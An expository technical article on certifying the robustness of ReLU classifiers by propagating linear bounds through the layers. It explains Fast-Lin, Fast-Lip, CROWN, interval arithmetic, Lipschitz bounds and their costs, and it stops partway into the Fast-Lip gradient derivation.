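# Certifying neural network robustness by propagating bounds through the layers: Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN

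## What does it mean to certify that a network is robust?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on whole regions of inputs, not only on the inputs tested. Robustness certification is a branch of it, usually applied to classifiers, such as a network that takes the pixels of a photograph and names the object in it. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change to a particular input, below a stated size, can alter the classifier's answer. Three methods from 2018 made such proofs quick to compute for networks with thousands of neurons. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, and an overlapping group led by Zhang published CROWN later that year.

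The networks in question are feed-forward ReLU classifiers. The input is a list of numbers $x$, for example the 784 pixel values of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection. Each layer multiplies the numbers coming into it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and passes every result through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For layer $k$,

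$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} a^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad a^{(k)} = \max(0, z^{(k)}), \qquad a^{(0)} = x.$$

Each entry of $z^{(k)}$ belongs to one neuron. The last layer has no ReLU, and its outputs $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$ are the class scores. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Verification treats the trained weights and biases as fixed.

Interest in proofs of robustness grew out of a finding by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that led to a wrong answer. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random changes do far less damage. When they added heavy random noise to MNIST digits, a network still classified about half of the hardly readable images correctly, whereas deliberate changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.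 Testing a network on randomly disturbed inputs therefore gives little idea of the worst case.

### Distortion, margin and certified radius

To speak of a "small" change one needs a way to measure it, and the literature uses three. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input number, the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If every pixel of an MNIST digit shifts by 0.1, the change measures 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, 2.8 in $\ell_2$ and 78.4 in $\ell_1$, so a radius means nothing until one knows the norm. All inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the original input $x_0$ form a ball,

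$$B_p(x_0, \epsilon) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon\},$$

which for $\ell_\infty$ is a cube, for $\ell_2$ a sphere with its interior, and for $\ell_1$ a diamond.

Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts at $x_0$, and $j$ any rival class. The margin is the difference of their scores,

$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x).$$

The network's answer stays the same as long as its margin over every rival class is positive. The minimum adversarial distortion, $r_0$, is the size of the smallest change to $x_0$ that alters the answer. It is a property of the network and the input, and its value is generally unknown.

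Two kinds of computation close in on it from opposite sides. An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. If it finds one at distance 0.3, then $r_0$ is at most 0.3, but a better attack might have found one nearer. A certificate works from below. Suppose that someone proves a lower bound on the margin that holds for all inputs in the ball of radius $\epsilon$ (a margin bound), and that this bound is positive for every rival class. Then the ball contains no adversarial example, and $\epsilon$ is a certified radius, a proven lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion. So

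$$\text{certified radius} \;\le\; r_0 \;\le\; \text{size of any adversarial example found}.$$

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a case where the upper and lower bounds are close. For one input to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, it reports an adversarial example within $\ell_\infty$ distance 0.05 and a proof that none exists within 0.025, so the distance to the nearest one lies between these values. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, stresses that a failed attack proves nothing about safety, because security requires the lower bound and attacks supply only the upper one. A negative margin bound does not show that an adversarial example exists either, because the bound may be loose.

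A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) found in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that all the methods they covered were sound, but many gave up completeness for speed. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" for a safe input, which is inconvenient. Unsoundness is more serious because the verifier can return "safe" for an unsafe input, which defeats the purpose of certification.

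### The cost of an exact answer

One might hope to skip the bounds and compute $r_0$ itself. Katz and colleagues showed why this is unlikely to work in general: deciding whether some allowed input drives a ReLU network to a forbidden output is NP-complete. Problems in this class have solutions that are easy to check, but no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take three inputs $q_1, q_2, q_3$, each 0 or 1. The expression

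$$1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can compute "or". Subtracting an input from 1 gives "not", and adding up the results shows whether all the clauses of a formula hold at once. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would then also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of satisfying a list of three-part clauses.

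The original argument had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. Their version also makes it plain where the difficulty sits. Once one fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is an ordinary linear function, and linear programming can search the ball efficiently. The trouble is the number of on/off patterns, up to $2^n$ for $n$ neurons. With a bounded number of ReLUs the problem becomes tractable, but a single hidden layer is already enough to make it hard if that layer can be as wide as one likes. (Strictly, NP-completeness concerns the search for a violating input. The claim that a certificate makes, that *every* input in the ball is safe, is the mirror image, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) accordingly lists it as coNP-complete.)

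Worst-case theorems can be misleading, since the networks people train might happen to be easy. The early experiments were not encouraging on this score. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, is sound and complete in its mathematical design, and it avoids most of the $2^n$ patterns by splitting a neuron into its on and off cases only when it has to. They ran it on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs and 300 ReLUs each. At the most expensive of the five points they tested for robustness, the time grew steeply with the radius:

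| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Time to prove robustness |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds (about 4 hours) |

A proof about the network's advice over a larger region took about 50 hours and more than half a million case splits, and another query timed out. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs and often many thousands of neurons. Complete verifiers have improved a great deal since, and an annual competition now compares tools on common benchmarks and hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. But in 2018, anyone who wanted a guarantee for an image classifier of ordinary size had to settle for a lower bound on $r_0$, and even a good approximation is hard to guarantee in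 the worst case.

### Bounds from the steepness of the network

The oldest lower bound rests on a simple thought. If the margin at $x_0$ is 10 and it can fall by at most 5 for each unit of distance, no adversarial example lies closer than 2. The largest rate at which a function can change is its Lipschitz constant, and for a margin with Lipschitz constant $L_j$ the certified radius is

$$\min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j}.$$

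The remaining task is to find an $L_j$ that is provably large enough. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer separately. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and a weight matrix stretches distances by at most its operator norm. In $\ell_2$, this norm is the matrix's largest singular value; in $\ell_\infty$, it is the largest sum of absolute weights along any row (*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, 2018). The product of the norms over all layers bounds how much the whole network can stretch distances.

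This proof is valid and takes almost no time to compute, but its guarantee is very weak. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the period, Szegedy and colleagues computed norms between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers with weights. These multiply to about 790,000, so even a comfortable margin of 10 would give a certified $\ell_2$ radius of only about 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small product guarantees there are no adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that they exist.

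Depth makes the problem worse because the product can grow exponentially with the number of layers, as *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out. On MNIST classifiers with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, Weng and colleagues found that the average $\ell_\infty$ radius from this method fell from 0.00263 with two layers to 0.00007 with three and 0.00001 with four, while the attacks they ran on the same networks needed changes of roughly 0.13 or more. The decline in $\ell_2$ was milder. The product is so loose because it combines the worst case of each layer, and the change that one layer stretches the most will seldom come out in the direction that the next layer stretches the most. The product also doesn't depend on $x_0$, so it covers every possible input, including regions where quite different neurons are on.

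One remedy is to consider how steep the margin is only near $x_0$. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived local lower bounds for individual inputs, but their neural network formula covered only networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extended the theory to ReLU networks of any depth and estimated the local steepness by sampling. To compute a score called CLEVER, the algorithm samples random points in a ball around $x_0$, using 500 batches of 1,024 points each in the paper's experiments. At each point it computes the gradient of the margin, the vector of its slopes along every input coordinate, and it keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch. If the steepness has a ceiling,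 these maxima should follow a distribution given by extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The algorithm fits that distribution to the data, takes its upper limit as the estimated ceiling, and divides the margin by it to get the score. The method ran on ImageNet classifiers far too large for Reluplex.

But the CLEVER score is not a certificate. A true lower bound can never exceed the size of a known adversarial example. In the CLEVER paper's own measurements on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score did so on up to 25% of the images, depending on the attack and its target, though usually by a small amount. Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He also built a case where the error has no limit, by placing a staircase function in front of a fragile network to round each pixel to one of 255 levels. The network remains about as fragile as before, but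 its output is flat between the steps, so the sampled gradients are all zero and the score wrongly indicates high robustness. Replacing the vertical steps with very narrow ramps satisfies the continuity condition in CLEVER's theory, but random samples will still almost never land on a ramp. The construction does not show how often trained networks behave like this, but a guarantee has to cover the points that sampling misses.

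### Interval arithmetic

Another approach is to bound the values inside the network rather than its steepness. Interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight, and the highest value uses the opposite ends. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The method takes little more computation than running the network twice, and it is sound because the true value always lies inside the computed range.

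Its weakness shows up in two lines:

$$x \in [0,1],\; y \in [2,3] \;\Rightarrow\; y - x \in [2-1,\; 3-0] = [1, 3]$$

$$x \in [0,1] \;\Rightarrow\; x - x \in [0-1,\; 1-0] = [-1, 1]$$

The first range is exact, but the second should contain only zero. The rule treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, when they are the same number. The same problem occurs throughout a neural network, since all the neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs.

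*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy steering network to show how interval arithmetic can overestimate the output range. The inputs are a distance $x$ between 4 and 6 and an angle $y$ between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes $2x + 3y$, another computes $x + y$, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic gives the neurons the ranges $[11, 27]$ and $[5, 11]$, and the output the range $[0, 22]$. If safety requires a steering angle below 20, this range can't prove the network safe. But the output can't reach 22, because that would require $x = 6$ and $y = 5$ in the first neuron and $x = 4$ and $y = 1$ in the second.

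Wang and colleagues avoided this by carrying formulas forward instead of numbers. Both neurons are positive over the whole input range, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the output is $(2x + 3y) - (x + y) = x + 2y$. Substituting the input ranges only at this last step gives $[6, 16]$, which is exact and proves the property. But if a neuron's value may be negative for some allowed inputs and positive for others, no single linear formula describes its ReLU's output. For the bounds that could change sign in this way, they went back to plain numbers, which no longer track how the bounds depend on the inputs from that neuron onward.

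## How does Fast-Lin carry input bounds through the layers?

Fast-Lin, the main algorithm of Weng and colleagues, replaces the ReLU of each neuron whose value before the ReLU can change sign with two straight lines, one below the function and one above it. A sum of linear functions is linear, so the algorithm can rewrite a bound on any later neuron in terms of earlier layers, one layer at a time, until the bound depends only on the input. The minimum of this linear function over a ball of inputs has a simple formula.

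### Two parallel lines for an unstable neuron

Suppose for now that we know a neuron's pre-activation bounds, numbers $l$ and $u$ such that its value $z$ before the ReLU satisfies $l \le z \le u$ for every input in the ball. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always on and outputs $z$. If $u \le 0$, it is always off and outputs 0. Only unstable neurons, those with $l < 0 < u$, need approximation.

The graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$ starts at the point $(l, 0)$, runs flat to the origin, and then climbs to $(u, u)$. Because it only ever bends upwards, the straight line joining its two ends lies on or above it. That line has slope $u/(u-l)$ and crosses zero at $l$. For the line underneath, Fast-Lin takes the same slope but passes through the origin. When $z$ is positive, this line is below the ReLU because its slope is less than 1. When $z$ is negative, the line is negative while the ReLU's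 output is zero. So for every $z$ between $l$ and $u$,

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\, z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

The two lines have the same slope, $d = u/(u-l)$, so the vertical distance between them is the same everywhere, namely $-dl = u|l|/(u-l)$. This distance is 0.5 for a neuron that ranges from $-1$ to $1$, but only about 0.09 for one that ranges from $-0.1$ to $1$ or from $-1$ to $0.1$. The bounds therefore lose little precision on a neuron that is nearly always on or nearly always off.

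A line through the origin stays below the ReLU for any slope between 0 and 1, and CROWN later made use of this choice of slope. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines because they reduce the computation. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) derived the same layer bounds from the dual of a linear program.

### One hidden layer

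With a single hidden layer, the $j$-th class score is

$$f_j(x) = \sum_r W^{(2)}_{j,r} \max(0, z_r) + b^{(2)}_j, \qquad z_r = W^{(1)}_{r,:}\,x + b^{(1)}_r,$$

where $W^{(1)}_{r,:}$ is the row of weights leading into neuron $r$. To bound the score from below, one needs a lower bound on each term of the sum. Suppose neuron $r$ is unstable and its outgoing weight $W^{(2)}_{j,r}$ is 2. The term is small when the ReLU's output is small, so the lower line applies: $2\max(0,z) \ge 2dz$. If the outgoing weight is $-2$, the term is small when the ReLU's output is *large*. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the upper line gives the lower bound: $-2\max(0,z) \ge -2d(z-l)$. The sign of the outgoing weight therefore decides which line to use. Picking the wrong one would produce a number above the true minimum, and the verifier would be unsound.

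Both choices contain the same expression, the weight times $dz$. The upper line only adds a constant. If one sets $d = 1$ for neurons that are always on and $d = 0$ for those that are always off, the bound for the whole score is

$$f^L_j(x) = \sum_r W^{(2)}_{j,r}\, d_r \left(W^{(1)}_{r,:}\,x + b^{(1)}_r\right) \;-\! \sum_{\substack{r \text{ unstable} \\ W^{(2)}_{j,r} < 0}} \! W^{(2)}_{j,r}\, d_r\, l_r \;+\; b^{(2)}_j.$$

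In the second sum, the weight and $l_r$ are both negative, so their product is positive and the minus sign lowers the bound. The upper bound $f^U_j$ has the same form, except that the second sum runs over the unstable neurons with positive weights.

### Back-substitution through many layers

In a network with $m$ layers the same replacement works repeatedly, starting at the output. The score is $f_j(x) = W^{(m)}_{j,:}\, a^{(m-1)} + b^{(m)}_j$, where $a^{(m-1)}$ holds the ReLU outputs of the last hidden layer. To keep track of the slopes, put those of layer $k$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D^{(k)}$ that is zero elsewhere:

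$$D^{(k)}_{r,r} = \begin{cases} u^{(k)}_r / (u^{(k)}_r - l^{(k)}_r) & \text{if neuron } r \text{ is unstable,} \\ 1 & \text{if it is always on,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is always off.} \end{cases}$$

Replacing every ReLU in layer $m-1$ with the appropriate line gives

$$f_j(x) \;\ge\; A^{(m-1)}_{j,:}\left(z^{(m-1)} - H^{(m-1)}_{:,j}\right) + b^{(m)}_j, \qquad A^{(m-1)} = W^{(m)} D^{(m-1)}.$$

The vector $H^{(m-1)}_{:,j}$ records where the upper line was necessary. Its entry for neuron $r$ is $l_r$ if the neuron is unstable and $A^{(m-1)}_{j,r}$ is negative, and zero otherwise. (The slopes in $D$ are never negative, so multiplying by them cannot flip the sign of a weight.)

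The values $z^{(m-1)}$ are themselves weighted sums, $W^{(m-1)} a^{(m-2)} + b^{(m-1)}$. Substituting this turns the bound into

$$f_j(x) \;\ge\; \left[A^{(m-1)}_{j,:} W^{(m-1)}\right] a^{(m-2)} + b^{(m)}_j + A^{(m-1)}_{j,:}\left(b^{(m-1)} - H^{(m-1)}_{:,j}\right).$$

This has the form of the original expression, a row of weights times some ReLU outputs plus a constant, but it now refers to a layer one step closer to the input. The bracket plays the part of the outgoing weights. One looks at the signs of its entries, chooses lines for layer $m-2$ accordingly, and carries on. The coefficient matrices follow the rule

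$$A^{(k-1)} = A^{(k)}\, W^{(k)}\, D^{(k-1)}, \qquad D^{(0)} = I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, since the input passes through no ReLU. Each step leaves a constant behind. When only the input remains, the result is

$$f^L_j(x) = A^{(0)}_{j,:}\, x + b^{(m)}_j + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} A^{(k)}_{j,:}\left(b^{(k)} - H^{(k)}_{:,j}\right).$$

The upper bound $f^U_j$ uses a matrix $T$ in place of $H$, with $l_r$ in the entries where the coefficient of an unstable neuron is positive. In their main theorem, Weng and colleagues prove that $f^L_j(x) \le f_j(x) \le f^U_j(x)$ for every $x$ in the ball. This follows from the derivation because each replacement can only lower the expression for $f^L_j$ or raise the one for $f^U_j$, and the pre-activation bounds that justify the replacements hold throughout the ball.

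Parallel lines bring a practical advantage here. The matrices $A$ are identical for the upper and the lower bound, so one pass backwards yields both, and only the constants differ. Subtracting one bound from the other gives the total slack that the lines have introduced:

$$f^U_j(x) - f^L_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \; \sum_{r \text{ unstable in layer } k} \left|A^{(k)}_{j,r}\right| \left|l^{(k)}_r\right|.$$

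It does not depend on $x$. If no neuron is unstable, it is zero and the bound is exact, as it was for Wang and colleagues' toy steering network.

One could also carry a pair of linear functions of the input forwards, updating them at each layer, instead of starting from the output. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) calls these the forward and backward modes of the same kind of analysis. The advantage of the backward mode is that a neuron's contributions can cancel before one has to choose a line to bound it. Suppose the output is $P - Q$, where $P$ and $Q$ are neurons that are always on, and both receive the output of the same unstable neuron $R$ with weight 1. Back-substitution gives $R$ a coefficient of $1 - 1 = 0$, so the gap between the upper and lower lines for $R$ doesn't affect the bound. In the forward mode, the lower bound on $P$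 uses the lower line for $R$ and the upper bound on $Q$ uses the upper line, so the gap remains in the bound on $P - Q$ even though $R$ has no effect on the output.

### From a linear function to a number

The bound $f^L_j$ is still a function of $x$, and a certificate needs its smallest value over the ball. Write $\alpha$ for the row of coefficients $A^{(0)}_{j,:}$, and write the input as $x_0 + \epsilon v$, where $v$ has $\ell_p$ norm at most 1. Then

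$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon} \alpha \cdot x \;=\; \alpha \cdot x_0 - \epsilon \max_{\|v\|_p \le 1} (-\alpha) \cdot v$$

$$=\; \alpha \cdot x_0 - \epsilon\, \|\alpha\|_q, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The last step uses the definition of a dual norm: the largest value that a linear function with coefficients $\alpha$ can take on the unit ball of one norm is the dual norm of $\alpha$, and the dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$. (The same fact often goes by the name of Hölder's inequality, as in *Fast and Complete* (2020), a later verifier built on this kind of bound.)

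In $\ell_\infty$, the worst change shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the unfavourable direction, so the loss is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the $\ell_1$ norm of $\alpha$. In $\ell_1$, the worst change shifts only the input whose coefficient is largest in absolute value, so the loss is $\epsilon$ times that absolute value. In $\ell_2$, the worst change points in the direction opposite to $\alpha$, and the loss is $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_2$ norm of $\alpha$, because $\ell_2$ is its own dual.

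Adding the constants gives a lower bound that holds for the whole ball,

$$\gamma^L_j = A^{(0)}_{j,:}\, x_0 - \epsilon \left\|A^{(0)}_{j,:}\right\|_q + b^{(m)}_j + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} A^{(k)}_{j,:}\left(b^{(k)} - H^{(k)}_{:,j}\right),$$

and an upper bound $\gamma^U_j$ with $+\epsilon$ in place of $-\epsilon$ and $T$ in place of $H$. No optimisation solver is necessary, whatever the norm.

### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

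So far the derivation has taken $l$ and $u$ for granted in every hidden layer. Fast-Lin computes them with the same formula, going through the layers in order. The values $z^{(1)}$ in the first layer are linear functions of the input, with no ReLU in between, so the dual norm gives their exact ranges over the ball:

$$l^{(1)}_r = W^{(1)}_{r,:}\, x_0 + b^{(1)}_r - \epsilon \left\|W^{(1)}_{r,:}\right\|_q, \qquad u^{(1)}_r = W^{(1)}_{r,:}\, x_0 + b^{(1)}_r + \epsilon \left\|W^{(1)}_{r,:}\right\|_q.$$

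These ranges determine which neurons in layer 1 are unstable and which lines to draw for them. The algorithm then treats each neuron of layer 2 as the output of a two-layer network and back-substitutes to the input to obtain $l^{(2)}$ and $u^{(2)}$. With the lines for layers 1 and 2 in place, it does the same for each neuron of layer 3, and continues through the remaining hidden layers, back-substituting all the way to the input each time.

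The hidden layers' pre-activation bounds can also be found with less computation. One option, which *BaB-prob* (2025) lists beside the full procedure, is to use interval arithmetic for these bounds and back-substitution only for the output. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a compromise for CROWN, which processes layers in the same order as Fast-Lin. This method substitutes back through only a fixed number of layers, then plugs in the linear functions already found for the layer reached. It saves work but loses any cancellation that would have happened further back.

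According to *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021), Fast-Lin's bounds are tighter than those of interval arithmetic because they pass through linear functions of the whole network. This is usually true, but interval arithmetic is sometimes tighter. For a single ReLU whose input ranges from $-1$ to $1$, it gives the exact output range $[0, 1]$, while Fast-Lin's lower line has slope 0.5 and falls to $-0.5$, although a ReLU's output is never negative. In a deep network, this loss is normally small compared with the gain from tracking shared inputs. Both methods give sound bounds, so one can compute both and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

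### Bounding the margin instead of two scores

Class $c$ is certified to beat a rival $j$ if the lowest possible score of $c$ exceeds the highest possible score of $j$. This test can be too pessimistic, as interval arithmetic was for $x - x$, because the two extremes may occur at different inputs.

Since the last layer has no ReLU, the margin $g_j = f_c - f_j$ is the output of a network whose last layer has a single neuron, with weights $W^{(m)}_{c,:} - W^{(m)}_{j,:}$ and bias $b^{(m)}_c - b^{(m)}_j$. Fast-Lin substitutes this neuron at the start, so it can bound the margin directly without extra computation. The resulting bound is never looser than the difference of separate bounds. If $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_j$ are the input coefficients of the two scores, the loss due to the change in the input is $\epsilon\|\alpha_c - \alpha_j\|_q$ for the margin, against $\epsilon(\|\alpha_c\|_q + \|\alpha_j\|_q)$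 for the separate scores. Most of this loss cancels when the two scores respond similarly to a change in the input. The constants from the unstable neurons obey a similar inequality.

The same trick works with interval arithmetic. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) folds the class difference into the last layer's weights for the same reason. *Certified but Private* (2026), which puts this kind of backward pass inside a cryptographic proof, also merges the last layer with the property to be shown.

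### Searching for the certified radius

The steps so far check whether the margin bound is positive for a ball of a given size $\epsilon$. The certified radius is the largest $\epsilon$ for which it is. As Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) explain in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, the CROWN paper, we can't find this radius by setting the formula for $\gamma^L_j$ to zero and solving for $\epsilon$. Although $\epsilon$ appears explicitly in only one place in the formula, the coefficients and constants also depend on it, because a larger ball widens the pre-activation bounds, which changes the slopes and makes more neurons unstable.

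Fast-Lin uses binary search to choose which ball sizes to test. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a naive alternative, repeating the test with larger and larger balls until it fails. For an input $x_0$ with predicted class $c$ and a rival class $j$, the whole algorithm runs as follows.

1. Replace the last layer with the single neuron that computes the margin $f_c - f_j$.
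2. Choose a starting value for $\epsilon$.
3. Compute the bounds $l^{(1)}$ and $u^{(1)}$ of the first layer from the dual norm.
4. For each further hidden layer $k$ in turn, sort the neurons of layer $k-1$ into always on, always off and unstable, and form $D^{(k-1)}$. Then back-substitute every neuron of layer $k$ to the input and apply the dual norm to get $l^{(k)}$ and $u^{(k)}$.
5. Back-substitute the margin in the same way to get the margin bound.
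6. If the margin bound is positive, record $\epsilon$ as certified and try a larger value. Otherwise try a smaller one. Return to step 3 with the new value.
7. Stop when the search is accurate enough or has reached its limit of trials. The largest recorded $\epsilon$ is the certified radius against class $j$.

Repeating this for every rival and taking the smallest result gives a radius within which no other class can overtake $c$. Weng and colleagues allowed at most 15 trials per search in their experiments. Fifteen halvings narrow an interval by a factor of more than 30,000, so the search is usually accurate enough. Wong and Kolter used Newton's method, which follows the slope of the bound towards its zero, and needed five or six steps.

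Binary search assumes that once the test fails, it also fails for every larger ball. Wong and Kolter state that their certificate behaves in this way, but with these lines there are exceptions. Consider a margin that depends on one input number,

$$g(x) = \max(0,\, 10 - x) + 3\max(0,\, x - 1) - 8.74, \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

The true margin never drops below 0.26, so no adversarial example exists at any distance. Fast-Lin's lower bound on the margin is 0.26 at $\epsilon = 1$. It falls to about $-0.008$ at $\epsilon = 1.73$, where the test fails, and rises to $0.01$ at $\epsilon = 2$, where the test succeeds. The neuron $x - 1$ is unstable in both of the larger balls. As its range widens, its lower line becomes steeper and offsets more of the other neuron's fall.

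Such cases don't affect soundness. A positive margin bound at $\epsilon = 2$ certifies that ball and therefore the ball of radius 1.73 inside it, even though the direct test failed there. The only risk is that the search returns a smaller radius than the bounds could have certified.

### What it costs

Suppose each of the $m$ layers has $n$ neurons. Running the network on one input takes about $mn^2$ multiplications. Back-substituting a single neuron takes about as many, since it multiplies one row of coefficients through the weight matrices in the opposite direction. The final step for the margin therefore takes little computation, and almost all of the work is in the hidden layers, each of which has $n$ neurons to bound. Bounding one hidden layer takes on the order of $mn^3$ multiplications, and bounding all of them takes on the order of $m^2n^3$, as Zhang and colleagues calculate. The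 amount of computation is usually described as similar to forward propagation, which is right for bounding one layer if the forward pass is on a batch of $n$ inputs. With a thousand neurons per layer, bounding one layer takes roughly as much arithmetic as classifying a thousand images.

Because the bounding lines are parallel, the slopes in $D$ are the same whether a coefficient is positive or negative. Fast-Lin can therefore save the matrix products from one layer and extend them for the next, recomputing only which constants to include. Nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication, which is why *BaB-prob* calls the approach well suited to graphics processors.

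The growth with input size is harder to avoid. Wong and Kolter describe their version of the computation as passing an identity matrix through the network, which amounts to one sample for each input number, plus one more pass for each unstable neuron. They call this the part of their method that scales worst. For an MNIST digit, the identity matrix amounts to 784 samples. They considered the computation completely infeasible for ImageNet photographs, which have around 150,000 input numbers at the usual resolution.

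The obvious alternative to Fast-Lin in 2018 was linear programming, in which a general-purpose solver minimises the margin subject to linear constraints on every neuron. Weng and colleagues timed Fast-Lin against a commercial solver on a single processor core. To reduce the solver's work, they gave it Fast-Lin's bounds for the hidden layers and used it only for the output. The times are averages per image for the complete search against one randomly chosen rival class, and a dash means that the solver was too slow to use. CIFAR is a collection of small colour photographs.

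| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 s | 20.8 s |
| | $\ell_2$ | 0.13 s | 195 s |
| | $\ell_1$ | 0.14 s | 48.1 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | $\ell_\infty$ | 1.12 s | 52.7 s |
| | $\ell_2$ | 0.91 s | 714 s |
| | $\ell_1$ | 0.86 s | 109 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | $\ell_\infty$ | 2.25 s | – |
| CIFAR, 6 layers of 2,048 | $\ell_\infty$ | 37.0 s | – |

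In $\ell_\infty$ the solver's certified radii were about a tenth larger than Fast-Lin's, but it took roughly 50 to 130 times as long to compute them. The speed difference is greatest in $\ell_2$, where the ball is round and the solver must handle a quadratic constraint. For Fast-Lin, the choice of norm changes only the last line of the calculation. Using the solver for the hidden layers as well, one neuron at a time, was practical only on toy networks with 20 neurons per layer. On those networks, with three layers and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the solver took about 7 seconds per image and Fast-Lin took 6 milliseconds.

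The solver also has to start again for each rival class, whereas back-substitution can bound all the margins together by giving the last layer one row per rival. The hidden-layer bounds take most of the computation and are the same for every rival, so at a given $\epsilon$ bounding nine margins takes hardly more work than bounding one. Because of this efficiency, larger verifiers still use the procedure as a component. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes back-substitution, which it calls symbolic bound tightening, as a common and lightweight way to narrow the ranges of neurons, and lists linear programming as the alternative.

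## How does Fast-Lip certify robustness by bounding the gradient?

Fast-Lip, the other algorithm in the Fast-Lin paper by Weng and colleagues, computes an upper bound on the steepness of the margin anywhere in the ball and divides the margin at $x_0$ by that bound. CLEVER estimates the maximum steepness from samples, whereas Fast-Lip proves its bound, using the pre-activation bounds from Fast-Lin to find which neurons could switch on or off inside the ball.

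### From steepness to a certified radius

Let $g$ be the margin over one rival class, and suppose that its gradient satisfies $\|\nabla g(x)\|_q \le L$ for every $x$ in the ball $B_p(x_0, \epsilon)$, where $\ell_q$ is the dual of $\ell_p$. The straight line from $x_0$ to any other point of the ball stays inside the ball. Along it, each step of length $s$ lowers the margin by at most $Ls$, so

$$g(x) \;\ge\; g(x_0) - L\,\|x - x_0\|_p.$$

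The margin therefore stays positive for every change smaller than

$$\min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\; \epsilon\right).$$

The certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and the margin divided by $L$, because $L$ bounds the gradient only inside the ball. If the margin is 2 and $L$ is 5 in a ball of radius 0.3, the quotient is 0.4, but the certified radius is only 0.3. A larger ball raises this limit but usually raises $L$ as well, since more neurons can switch on or off. Weng and colleagues suggest using binary search to find the best radius for the ball.

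A ReLU network has no gradient at points where a neuron's value is zero. This is not a problem because the network is piecewise linear, and its slope in any direction from such a point equals the slope of one of the adjoining pieces. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a general theorem of this kind, and *LipBaB* (2021) concludes that one can ignore these points when computing the Lipschitz constant.

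### The gradient as a product of matrices

For a fixed input, each ReLU multiplies its neuron's value by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. Put these numbers for layer $k$ on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda^{(k)}$, and let $w = W^{(m)}_{c,:} - W^{(m)}_{j,:}$ be the last-layer weights of the margin. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla g(x) = w\,\Lambda^{(m-1)} W^{(m-1)} \cdots \Lambda^{(2)} W^{(2)} \Lambda^{(1)} W^{(1)}.$$

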